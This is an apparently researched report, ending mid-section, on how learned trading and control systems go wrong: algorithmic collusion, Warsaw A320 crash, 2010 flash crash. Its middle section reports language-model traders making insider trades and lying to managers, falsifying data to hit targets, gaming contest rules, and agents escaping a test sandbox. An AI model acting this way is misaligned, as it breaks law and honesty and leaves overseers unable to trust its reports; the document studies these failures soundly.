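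The researchers trained a new agent against the original agents' average selling schedule to find a profitable way to deviate. They then forced one of the original agents to make the new agent's first trade and let it trade freely afterward. They compared the results when the other agent could respond with the results when it kept to its usual schedule.

The other agent sold more in periods two to five and less later, which lowered the price while the first agent still had units to sell. In all 10,000 comparisons, the first agent lost more from this than it gained by deviating. The comparisons covered ten pairs of agents, with each agent in a pair deviating in 500 trials. There was almost no noise, so the trials in each set of 500 were nearly identical, and the evidence is closer to 20 independent comparisons.

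The responding agent lost almost nothing by punishing its rival, but other selling schedules would have been better for it and less harmful to the rival. The response was therefore more than a self-interested adjustment to the changed price. The agent also had not found the best response for its own objective, so more training might make the punishment disappear. The study did not test agents that had learned to sell without a rival. If those agents also sold faster after an unexpected price fall, the punishment could be a general selling habit rather than something learned from competing.

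This study and the audit both test for punishment by forcing an agent to deviate from cooperation, but their trading results differ. Differences between the markets may explain much of this. Koulouris and Campajola set random price changes almost to zero, so an agent could work out its rival's trade from the price. The extra selling was only a few hundredths of a unit per period, and real price movements could easily hide such small trades. Their agents also compete for the same falling price throughout a sale, while Tran and Yu's traders receive a new asset value each period. The result fits Dou and colleagues' finding that low noise makes punishment possible, but it does not explain why the punishment was too weak in the audit's version of their low-noise market.

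### Different causes need different remedies

Other traders can lose just as much whether the cause is punishment or a shared learning error. But if the cause is punishment, a firm that makes its program compete harder loses money as soon as its rivals respond. If it is a learning error, nobody retaliates and the firm makes money. Competition might therefore correct a learning error over time, if someone notices the opportunity.

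Regulators could make punishment harder by giving traders less information about their rivals' actions. Dou and colleagues' results suggest that this could backfire if the traders hold back because of a learning error, which less informative prices make worse. In that case, changing how the programs learn would be better. This worked in the audit when the programs were taught what other orders would have earned, though a real trader often doesn't know how the market would have reacted to a different order.

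Another possibility is to keep some randomness in the programs' choices. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) studies simple learning programs that raise prices without threatening each other. High prices always emerge when two identical programs use a learning rule with no randomness, but they never last under a broad class of rules that keep some choices random. Dou and colleagues' programs gradually stopped making random choices, which left their mistaken estimates in place. But random orders cost money, so a firm may not want to keep placing them.

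If programs do punish each other, developers can train them not to. Koulouris and Campajola's CURB method penalizes an agent for changing its behavior in response to past events and shows it examples of rivals departing from collusion without being punished. In simulated markets, it reduced both collusive results and retaliation.

*The Illusion of Collusion* notes that US antitrust cases often need some evidence of intentional coordination, which independently trained programs may not provide. The columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion", asking how there could be a secret agreement when the researchers deny any agreement. Dou and colleagues avoid this objection by defining collusion through behavior and profits, but their definition also covers the learning error. Fortune (2025) reported that the programs formed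 "price-fixing cartels". That is misleading for the noisy markets, where no trader enforced anything.

### From simulated markets to real ones

The strongest reason for doubt is that most of the evidence comes from Q-learning. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is particularly common among firms that set prices with algorithms. It also cites work in which Q-learning programs did not collude when they made enough random choices. Dou and colleagues say that Q-learning is widely used in practice, but this does not show that competing trading firms use it as their simulations do.

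Q-learning is also slow. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) calculates that a pricing program with a 3,375-entry table needs 67,500 periods of random choices to try each entry 20 times on average. By the same calculation, Dou and colleagues' traders would need 930,000 periods. Random choices alone can't teach a program to collude, because a rival that acts randomly does not punish anyone.

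Firms can avoid this delay by training programs in simulators, which Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. But the programs would meet unfamiliar rivals in the real market. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a study in which collusion broke down when pricing programs moved from their training environment to a market. Learning errors could survive that move more easily than collusion, since Tran and Yu found a program could learn to trade too cautiously even without a rival.

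Collusion may also survive if firms use the same model. In the audit, two copies of a model trained against a cheater sometimes enforced high prices, although the model had never been trained against a copy of itself. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that markets can work well with many naive traders if their mistakes are independent and cancel out, but warns that programs trained on similar data may all make the same mistake, leaving nobody to correct it.

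*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* cites research on German gas stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Signs of collusion took a couple of years to develop, which suggests that slow learning may not prevent collusion. But a gas station can see its local rivals' posted prices, whereas a trader usually has to infer its rivals' actions from the market price. The German evidence is therefore a better guide to markets with a few visible competitors than to anonymous trading among many.

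## What do language models do when told to trade for profit within rules?

The trading programs in most of these simulated markets received their objective as a number, whereas a language model usually receives it as text. A firm can write "maximize returns, keep 10% in cash, and never trade on inside information" and connect the model to a brokerage account. The model then reads the limits along with the goal, and no solver rules out orders that break them. In tests of this kind, some models have never broken the rules and others have broken them in most runs.

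### A limit written in words

A solver excludes any order that violates a constraint, however profitable it would be. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it calculates from the text so far. A written rule changes those probabilities. It can make a forbidden order very unlikely, but other text, such as a demand for higher profits, can make the order more likely again. Even if a model has only a 1% chance of breaking a rule on any given day, it has a 92% chance of breaking it at least once in 250 trading days.

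Rules stated in words have an advantage because they can express limits that are hard to compute, such as a ban on misleading clients. The model may also apply a rule that the designer forgot to write, because its training text includes a lot about securities law. The controller that never braked had no such knowledge.

A firm can put an ordinary program between the model and the market to block forbidden orders. Such a program enforces a cash minimum well but is bad at catching insider trading, because an order to buy 1,000 shares looks the same whatever the reason for it.

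### The insider-trading experiment

The best-known test is reported in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 play Alpha, an automated trader at a fictional firm called WhiteStone. In a demonstration described by Fortune (2023), Alpha learned that the firm had struggled for several quarters and badly needed a turnaround. It then received a tip about a surprise merger, with a warning that management would not be happy to discover a trade based on it. In the full experiment, Alpha had also tried and failed to find good trades before the tip. After trading, it had to report to its manager.

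GPT-4 traded on the tip about three quarters of the time and usually gave the manager a different reason for the trade. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger in advance, it repeated the lie about 90% of the time. Without the message about the firm's poor performance, it made the illegal trade 10% of the time and left the tip out of its report 61% of the time. With no pressure at all, it never made the trade.

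When Scheurer and colleagues explicitly told the model that insider trading was forbidden, it made the trade much less often, but it still sometimes did so and then tended to lie about it. It also traded less often when the prompt described a higher chance of being caught. The rule therefore worked more like a penalty than a constraint, much as the collision-avoidance system gave an alert only when the risk was high enough to justify it. However, the experiment covered only one scenario, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

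### Whether newer models still do it

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, rebuilt the scenario for two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In his version, the trade has already happened and the model must say whether it received non-public information before the announcement. He measured the probability of a false answer directly from the model instead of counting lies in sampled replies. A false answer was more likely when the manager did not already know about the tip, by an average of 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The difference was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when he phrased the question positively, but only 8 and 1 when he phrased it negatively.

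This is evidence that newer models can still favor concealment when it would mislead somebody. It does not show how often they would make the trade or what the largest commercial models would do.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests for a broader kind of misconduct and now includes results for models from 2026. Each model was put in 40 simulated workplaces with files it could edit, a rule it had to follow and a performance target it could not reach honestly. In one workplace, the model had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but could find only 30. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 candidates. One version of each workplace told the model to reach the target, and the other only described what reaching it would bring. The table gives the percentage of runs in which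 the model deliberately broke a rule, as judged by a panel of other language models.

| Model | Target only described | Told to reach target | Both versions | Predecessor, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 21.2 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0 | 42.5 | 43.8 | 55.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4 | 69.2 | 62.8 | 40.0 |

Newer models were not reliably better. In nine comparisons of an older model with a newer one, the failure rate fell in five and rose in four, and the increases for GPT and Grok were too large to be chance. Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures in 40 workplaces, which is encouraging, but its true failure rate could still be almost 9%. Only four of the workplaces concerned finance, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often these models would break trading rules.

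*I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports a harsher test, in which a company's AI agent is told to help cover up fraud and violence. Of 16 models told to protect the company's profits, 12 followed the criminal instructions at least half the time, and seven always did. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted. Because the instructions were explicit, the test measures obedience more than a model's own choice to break a rule.

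### Orders that break written trading rules

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on ordinary trading rules. Each model started with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten simulated days. The prompt listed the rules, such as a ban on selling shares bought the same day. A separate program checked every order and blocked any that broke the rules. Luo and colleagues combined five sets of rules with three objectives and two personalities, cautious and aggressive, and planned five sessions for each of the 30 combinations.

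| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders that broke a market rule | 8.0% | 11.5% | 11.8% |
| Sessions with no orders at all | 42.5% | 10.7% | 17.2% |
| Orders that broke a rule, in sessions with orders | 14% | 13% | 14% |

The first row averages over sessions, counting a session without orders as having no violations. Dividing by the share of sessions with orders gives the last row, where the models are almost equal. GPT-6 Astra's better score therefore seems to come from trading less, not from following the rules more carefully when it trades. Kimi K3's figures are less certain because it completed only 77% of its sessions.

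Many of these violations were probably mistakes. The basic prompt left out some facts that the checker used, including how many shares the model had bought that day. But when GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable had these facts, the checker still blocked 7.8% and 12.3% of their orders, respectively, in the paired sessions. These figures include orders blocked for other reasons, such as a lack of cash.

The stated goal also seemed to affect how often orders were blocked. The checker blocked 14.6% of GPT-6 Astra's orders when the prompt asked for an aggressive trader and 3.2% when it asked for a cautious one. The other two models showed the same pattern, and all three had more orders blocked when told to maximize profit than when told to seek good returns within the rules. Asking them to avoid detection had no consistent effect. The price histories differed between these conditions, so the results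 suggest that the wording matters but do not isolate its effect.

In an earlier test, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that a stock had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule. Being able to quote a limit evidently doesn't ensure that a model will obey it. *LiveMACE* (2026), which tests trading agents in changing markets, also found mismatches between what agents wrote about rules and whether they complied. One agent stayed within every rule for thirty turns without mentioning any of them. Another reported that its holdings of two cryptocurrencies were over the limit when they were not, then explained in detail how it was dealing with the violation. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) found that harmless placebo feedback could make an agent sound more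 aware of risk, and that false criticism could make it needlessly cautious.

A confident explanation can also mislead another model. When Luo and colleagues asked Claude Fable to review 128 forbidden orders, it approved 8. It approved 19 when it could also read the trader's reasons, and 2 when instructed to check each rule explicitly.

### Trading with real money

The most public trial with real money is Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1. According to *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), Alpha Arena gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures without human intervention. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the balances at the end of the first season, which closed on November 3, 2025, after just over two weeks.

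| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together the models lost about 30% of the money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* says OpenAI's model lost 63%, though the balance ForkLog reported implies 59%. A second contest ended in December 2025. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12% and made money in all four competitions.

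Two weeks of trading volatile assets with borrowed money provides little evidence about skill. In longer tests on past data, reported in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, no agent earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market explained, and a simple trend-following rule made more than every agent. The title of *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) suggests that some agents seem to have an edge because they memorized outcomes during training.

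Profit also doesn't show whether a model followed its instructions. Grok 4.20 won the contest but broke rules more often than any other model in the workplace tests. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents* notes that Nof1 itself documented models contradicting their own trading plans and, in one version of the software, gaming its rules. These lapses are in some ways more informative than the staged scenarios because nobody designed a situation to provoke them, but there are too few observations to show how often such lapses occur.

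### Whether the objective or the story caused the misconduct

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the staged tests. One view is that a model under pressure to reach a goal overrides a rule it understands. If so, violations should increase with pressure even when the rule stays the same, and the model should be able to recognize them as wrong. GPT-4's behavior fits the first prediction, and the workplace tests fit the second. When Li, Fung and colleagues later showed models their own violations, seven of the eleven models that had committed any judged at least 82% of them unethical. This does not prove that the models took the rule into account when they acted, but it makes ignorance an unlikely explanation. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) similarly describes an agent that refused to break a rule under low pressure, in tasks unrelated to trading.

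Critics reply that the scenario encourages the act. A desperate firm, a secret tip and a warning about management are the opening of a familiar story, which a model trained on human writing may continue. If so, changing details of the setting should change the model's behavior even when the incentives stay the same. This happened in the workplace tests, where models doing two nearly identical tasks manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant application. Telling models to reach the target had a smaller effect, raising the violation rate across all the paired runs from 29% to 34%.

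Some scenarios plainly invite misconduct. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), a simulated wealth manager commits fraud by calling a function named "commit_derivative_deception". *I must delete the evidence* uses a scenario developed in exploratory tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and describes the first time that model openly covered up a crime as a breakthrough. Such tests are a sensible way to find a failure, but a scenario chosen because it produced misconduct in one model is a poor basis for estimating how often models fail in general.

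The pressure results from 2023 cannot settle the argument, because deleting the message about the firm's troubles removes both a source of pressure and part of the plot. Shkolnikov tried to separate the two. Giving the models a motive to conceal the tip had much less effect than giving them the strategy, which raised the probability of concealment by a further 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Telling the model that its goal was to maximize returns increased concealment even when concealment would lose money, which fits a model playing a greedy character better than one calculating profit. But the increase was smaller when concealment would lose money (3 points instead of 12 for Gemma). Shkolnikov calls this comparison exploratory because the models did not reliably register the payoffs.

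He concludes that the role and objective came from the prompt, so the experiments do not show that the model has a deceptive aim of its own. This is a fair objection to claims about a model's hidden intentions, but it matters less to a trading firm. The firm would also give the model a role and a profit objective, and it would face the same penalties if the model broke the law, whether or not the model was playing a part.

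A third possibility is that the model recognizes a test. This could push the results either way. A model might behave better because it expects someone to check, in which case tests understate the problem, or it might break the rules because nothing real is at stake. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) reports a simulation in which a trading agent faced requests based on a real collusion case. In more than 120,000 replies, the agent never mentioned the lawsuit, a court or a settlement. This suggests it did not recognize the case, but it could still have detected that it was in a simulation. Shkolnikov told his models that the trader and its gains were fictional, and the trader's goal still had a small effect on their answers.

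In June 2025, Fortune reported that such deception appeared only when researchers tested models with extreme scenarios. Models have since broken limits in tests that were not about honesty. Shkolnikov describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He regards this as strong evidence of a control risk but not of malice, because the test supplied the goal and the surrounding software kept the agents working toward it.

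### Compared with a trader that has never read the rule

Byrd's reinforcement learning trader, which learned to spoof, had no representation of the law. A ban on spoofing could affect it only if somebody changed its reward, its available actions or how it chose between them. It also could not read messages, so one about the firm's poor results would not have affected it.

A language model responds to both the ban and the message. A sentence can therefore reduce violations without retraining, but a sentence that changes neither the rules nor the profit from a trade can also increase them. The model's misconduct can also include giving a plausible but false account of why it traded. Byrd's agent could not do this, and left a record of orders and cancellations for an investigator to examine.

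A firm could also combine the two by training a language model further with a reward for profit alone. Training would then favor whatever earns the most, including profitable violations that nobody penalizes. The model could still recite the rule, much as several language models in the collusion audit wrote about retaliation but never retaliated.

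## What has gone wrong in real aircraft and real markets?

Most of the failures described so far happened in simulators or staged tests. In the best-known failures in real aircraft and markets, people had written the rules themselves instead of using a search to find them, and some of those rules were then applied in situations nobody had planned for. Two of these events still resemble a misspecified objective. In the 1993 airliner crash at Warsaw and the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, the software followed its instructions but relied on a measurement that no longer meant what its programmers had assumed.

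### An airliner that braked too late

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died, and 68 people survived. The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) reconstructs the landing second by second.

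An A320 slows down on the runway using spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise to reduce lift, which puts more of the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers direct part of the engines' thrust forward. Spoilers or reversers that deployed fully in flight could cause a crash, so the software allowed them only when sensors indicated that the aircraft had landed.

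| System | What the software required |
|---|---|
| Spoilers | a load of at least 6,300 kg on each of the two main landing-gear legs, or wheels turning faster than 72 knots (37 m/s) on both |
| Thrust reversers | the same load on both legs, whatever the wheel speed |
| Wheel brakes | wheels on both legs turning faster than 80% of a reference speed calculated by the brake computer |

The pilots could not override the conditions for the spoilers and reversers.

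Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The control tower reported a crosswind with a slight headwind. But a weather front was passing, and the aircraft landed with an 18-knot tailwind, above the limit of 10. It touched down at 87 m/s over the ground, compared with about 67 m/s for a normal landing in still air, so it had about 70% more kinetic energy to lose.

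The pilot banked slightly to the right to counter the crosswind, and the right wheels touched first. At that speed the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight, and nine seconds passed before the left landing gear was firmly on the ground. The spoilers could have deployed earlier if the wheels had been spinning fast enough, but wheels that barely touch the runway, or slide on a film of water, do not spin up properly. The commission thought the aircraft had probably been sliding on water from the beginning.

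| Seconds after first contact | Event | Distance along the runway | Speed over the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right wheels touch | 770 m | 87 m/s |
| 4 | pilots select full reverse thrust | 1,113 m | 84 m/s |
| 9 | left wheels touch | 1,525 m | 79 m/s |
| 11 | spoilers fully deployed | 1,680 m | 76 m/s |
| about 13 | wheel brakes begin to work | 1,830 m | 70 m/s |
| 14 | reversers reach full power | 1,900 m | 68 m/s |
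| 31 | aircraft leaves the runway | 2,800 m | 37 m/s |
| 34 | aircraft hits the embankment | 2,890 m | 30 m/s |

The condition for deploying the spoilers was partly circular. They would have put weight on the wheels, but they could not deploy until the wheels were already bearing weight or turning fast enough.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, objected that much of the online discussion of such accidents contained no numbers, so nobody could judge whether the computer's behavior had mattered. A rough calculation suggests that it did. Between the left wheels touching and the end of the runway, the aircraft decelerated at an average of about 1.9 m/s². If it had started slowing at that rate when the right wheels touched, it would have stopped after about 2,760 m, with 40 m of runway left. This assumes that the brakes would have worked equally well at a higher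 speed, which is doubtful on a wet surface. The delay was probably enough to cause the overrun, but the fast, late touchdown had already left almost no margin. The excess speed also contributed to the delay by keeping the weight off the wheels.

The commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes. The pilots had switched off their weather radar and not reacted to a cockpit display that showed the tailwind. They could still have abandoned the landing after touching down. The commission added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of the brakes, and that Lufthansa's manual did not explain how much more runway a faster approach would need.

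It recommended adding those distances to the manual. It also asked Airbus to study whether pilots should be able to use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency without meeting the software's conditions, and whether the reversers could use more engine power. An override of those conditions would have brought back some of the danger they were meant to prevent.

People wrote these conditions because a heavy load on both legs is strong evidence that an aircraft is on the ground. But an aircraft with a light load on one leg may already have landed. An optimizer could have produced the same error if its simulator had never included a fast landing on one leg in heavy rain.

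### The selling program of May 6, 2010

At Warsaw, the software used the load on the landing gear to determine whether the aircraft had landed. The selling program of May 6, 2010 used trading volume to determine how much it could sell, and its own sales added to that volume.

The official account of the 2010 flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited version of its summary. Share prices had already fallen that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index.

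The company used a program with a target of selling 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "but without regard to price or time". If volume rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program's target for the next minute would rise from 1,800 to 9,000, even if the price was collapsing.

The same company had made a sale of at least this size within the previous year, using both manual trading and programs that took price and time into account. In that sale, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On May 6, the program sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

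| Period | Contracts sold | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 to 2:45 p.m., until the market reached its low | 35,000 | 2,700 |
| 2:45 to 2:51 p.m., as prices recovered | 40,000 | 6,700 |

Volume was a poor guide because much of the trading was between traders who did not want to keep the contracts. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the first contracts and soon tried to sell them. In the roughly 15 seconds before the low, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. All these trades counted toward the volume that set the program's pace. Meanwhile, the value of waiting offers to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $58 million.

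A simple model shows how such a rule can feed itself. Suppose other traders would trade U contracts a minute anyway, and each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading within the minute, counting the first sale and any resales. The volume V in minute t is then

V(t) = U + 0.09 × m × V(t − 1)

If m is less than about 11, the volume eventually settles at U / (1 − 0.09m). With U at 20,000, it settles at these levels:

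| Trading caused by each contract sold (m) | Total volume per minute | Program sells per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 36,000 | 3,300 |
| 10 | 200,000 | 18,000 |
| 12 | keeps growing | keeps growing |

Nobody knows the value of m on May 6, and it would have changed from minute to minute. A limit on price, or on the number of contracts sold in an hour, would have broken the loop. The program's users had left out both, much as the designer in the braking example left out the need to stop. But the program simply followed the 9% target, without any search for a clever way to meet it.

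E-Mini prices fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

In the stock market, many firms' trading systems had paused automatically because prices were moving so fast. Market makers had to keep offering both to buy and to sell, and some did so with stub quotes, offers at prices so extreme that nobody was expected to accept them. When other offers disappeared, only the stub quotes remained, and some shares traded at one cent and others at $100,000. The stub quotes were specification gaming by people, since they satisfied the rule without giving anyone a realistic price. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones.

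### Did the program cause the crash?

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, thought the program had played a smaller part. It said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of volume while the program was running. The program made less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME Group also described the orders as legitimate hedging that adapted to how much the market could absorb.

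CME Group had an interest in defending its market and a customer's use of it, but its figures are compatible with the regulators' account. In the table above, more than half of the sales also came after the low. The program aimed at 9% of the previous minute's volume, so a share of less than 5% is roughly what the rule would produce in a panic. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, the program's share falls to 4.5% even though it is selling more contracts.

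The two sides mainly disagree about what to compare the program's sales with. CME Group compared them with all trading, including contracts that high-frequency traders passed back and forth. The regulators also looked at traders who were making longer-lasting changes to their positions. Between 2:32 and 2:45, those reducing their positions sold just over 80,000 contracts net, and those increasing them bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000, which was over 40% of these net sales and more than the 30,000 gap between sales and purchases. This comparison is a better measure of pressure on prices, because a contract bought and resold within seconds still needs a buyer who will hold it. It does not prove that prices would have held without the program, since other traders might have behaved differently.

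Later research supports part of the regulators' explanation. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) analyzed millisecond-level order-book data and found it consistent with a large, badly executed sale in an already nervous market. They doubted the US government's 2015 allegation that spoofing by Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, contributed to the crash. The order book contained many sell orders far from the current price, as the allegation implied, but on the days they studied, such orders had little or no effect on later prices.

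Aldrich and colleagues could not rule Sarao out completely, because some trading programs might have reacted to those distant orders. They also found that reported prices for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 became increasingly out of date as the crash began. The delay may have led traders to withdraw, or it may have been a side effect of heavy trading. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen offer suggestive evidence for another cause, a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets together. After such a breakdown, a large seller in one market has to rely on the buyers in that market.

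There is therefore good evidence that the selling program added a great deal of pressure at a bad time. The evidence that it was the sole or decisive cause is weaker, because nobody can observe what the market would have done that afternoon without it.

### A wrong installation and a deliberate decoy

Other trading disasters had little to do with a badly chosen objective. On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC found that Knight had installed new software on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth server still contained an old function, and new orders reused the signal that switched it on. The function kept sending orders to the market because it no longer checked whether earlier ones had been filled. A better objective for the new software would not have helped, because the eighth server was not running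 that software.

Michael Coscia, a futures trader in New Jersey, used a program that did what he intended. In 2011, it placed a small order that he wanted filled and much larger orders on the other side of the market, which it canceled within a fraction of a second. He made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks. A jury convicted him of spoofing and fraud in 2015, after the programmer who wrote the software testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would act as decoys. Byrd's learning agent learned a similar pattern of orders in a simulated market without anyone asking for decoys.

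### Learned systems in service

No learned system found a harmful strategy by itself in any of these events. The programs that learned to spoof or to punish their rivals did so in simulated markets. Loon's learned controller went into regular service, but the unexpected behavior its engineers described was useful. The Alpha Arena contest comes closer to being an example, but the models there gamed the rules of the contest software, which is different from manipulating a market.

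Outsiders can't easily tell whether a learned system has done something worse, particularly in finance. When an airliner crashes, investigators usually have wreckage, flight recorders and the manufacturer's documents. At Warsaw, they could establish when each leg touched the runway and which conditions the software had applied. Crash investigators would probably notice if a learned controller had been the cause.

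A clean accident record would be weak evidence of safety if few aircraft used learned controllers. If a controller has flown for n hours without an accident, its accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n per hour, with 95% confidence. After 10,000 hours, that upper limit is about one accident every 3,300 hours, which would be far too many for an airline.

Market regulators can also reconstruct events in great detail, but records of orders do not show where a strategy came from. Aldrich and colleagues note that even for the crash of 2010, analysts had no access to the specifications of the active trading programs. Prosecutors could ask Coscia's programmer what he had been told to build. With a learned system, they would need to examine the reward, the training data and the saved versions of the program, and a firm has good commercial reasons to keep these private.

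Even the firm may not know that its program makes money by misleading other traders, because such a program can look like one that predicts prices well, and owners have little reason to investigate a profit. Regulators' surveys can include only what firms have noticed and are willing to disclose. An enforcement case might describe a pattern of orders without establishing whether a person or a training process devised it.

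The absence of a public case in finance would therefore be weak evidence that none had happened. Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that a trading system has already learned a harmful strategy while in use. If such an event had a 90% chance of becoming public, hearing of none should lower that belief to about 9%. If it had only a 10% chance, the belief should fall only to about 47%. The chance of disclosure is unknown, but for a private trading firm it is probably closer to 10%.

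## How can a bad solution be caught before or during use, and what do regulators require?

Engineers try to find bad solutions before they lead to an accident or an enforcement case. This is especially important when a firm may never notice what its own program is doing. The right check depends on the source of the problem. If the evaluator may be wrong, engineers need another way to measure the result. If the objective may be incomplete, they can search for behavior that nobody wants. Some bad solutions will pass both checks, so engineers also limit what a controller can do once it is in use.

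### Checking the score

An optimizer that can edit its own simulator may raise its score by changing the physics. The simplest precaution is to let the search change only the controller. Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, did this for a reusable rocket that has to land upright. In their system, PRAXIST, groups of AI agents wrote and tested controllers over many rounds but could not alter the simulator, the starting positions or the scoring.

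The simulated rocket starts 2,000 m up with a mass of 29,200 kg. A landing succeeds only if the rocket is slow, upright, near its target and not short of fuel when its first leg touches the ground. The controller supplied with the task succeeded in 4% of 12,288 trials. PRAXIST reached 100%, and another automated optimizer reached 17%.

A perfect score should raise the same suspicion that led Feldt to find the overflow, but there are reasons to believe this one, at least within the simulator. The gains came in several steps instead of all at once, and the controller is ordinary code that an engineer can read, with no neural network. Its landings are also physically plausible. In 95% of trials it touched down at no more than 0.33 m/s, compared with 66 m/s for the original controller. It failed twice in a further test from 122,880 starting states.

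That test used the same simulator, so it would have repeated any of the simulator's faults. Li and colleagues do not claim that a real rocket would land this reliably. The simulator is simplified and gives the controller the rocket's exact position and speed. The search also reused the same sets of starting states, so the controller may be partly fitted to them. Scoring stops at first contact, so a rocket could bounce or break a leg afterward and still count as a success.

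Freezing the evaluator prevents tampering but preserves any fault already in it. A system can also affect its score through the data it supplies. In another PRAXIST project, the agents modified software that works out a drone's position from a laser scanner and a camera. The average error seemed to fall from 9.4 cm to 5.0 cm. But the evaluator used the time label on each position to look up the drone's true position, and the two versions labeled positions differently. The original used the time of publication, while the new version used the time of the measurement. Li and colleagues were able to apply the same timing rule to both versions on ten recordings, and on those the improvement disappeared.

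Simple physics checks can catch some faults without a second simulator. In the worked example, no controller can stop the aircraft within 300 m with a peak deceleration below 6 m/s², so a score of zero proves that the evaluator is wrong. Energy can be checked too. A 25,000 kg aircraft arriving at 84 m/s has about 88 MJ of kinetic energy, and the braking force summed over the stopping distance must account for nearly all of it. If a simulator stops the aircraft but records almost no force, its results are inconsistent. A few lines of code could have checked this for each of Feldt's simulated landings.

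When engineers don't know the best possible score, they can rerun the highest-scoring controller in a simulator that a different team wrote. If the scores differ greatly, at least one simulator mispredicts what this controller does. The same overflow is unlikely to occur in both simulators, though the two teams may share a wrong assumption about the physics.

In finance, the evaluator also has to exclude information about the future. PRAXIST's trading project trained a model on 36 months of data, skipped five trading days, tested it on the next quarter, and repeated this for 28 quarters. The chosen strategy grew by 53% a year, compared with 23% for holding the same 100 stocks in equal amounts. Li and colleagues also added a 0.5% cost to every purchase and sale, and the average quarterly return fell from 12.3% to 7.1%. Adding the cost is a useful check on one assumption, as removing drift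 is for a hedging program.

But they chose this strategy because it had the highest return in the project, so luck probably inflated the result. It had been tested with only one random seed and had broken three hard constraints. Another strategy passed the full set of tests but earned less.

### Searching for failures on purpose

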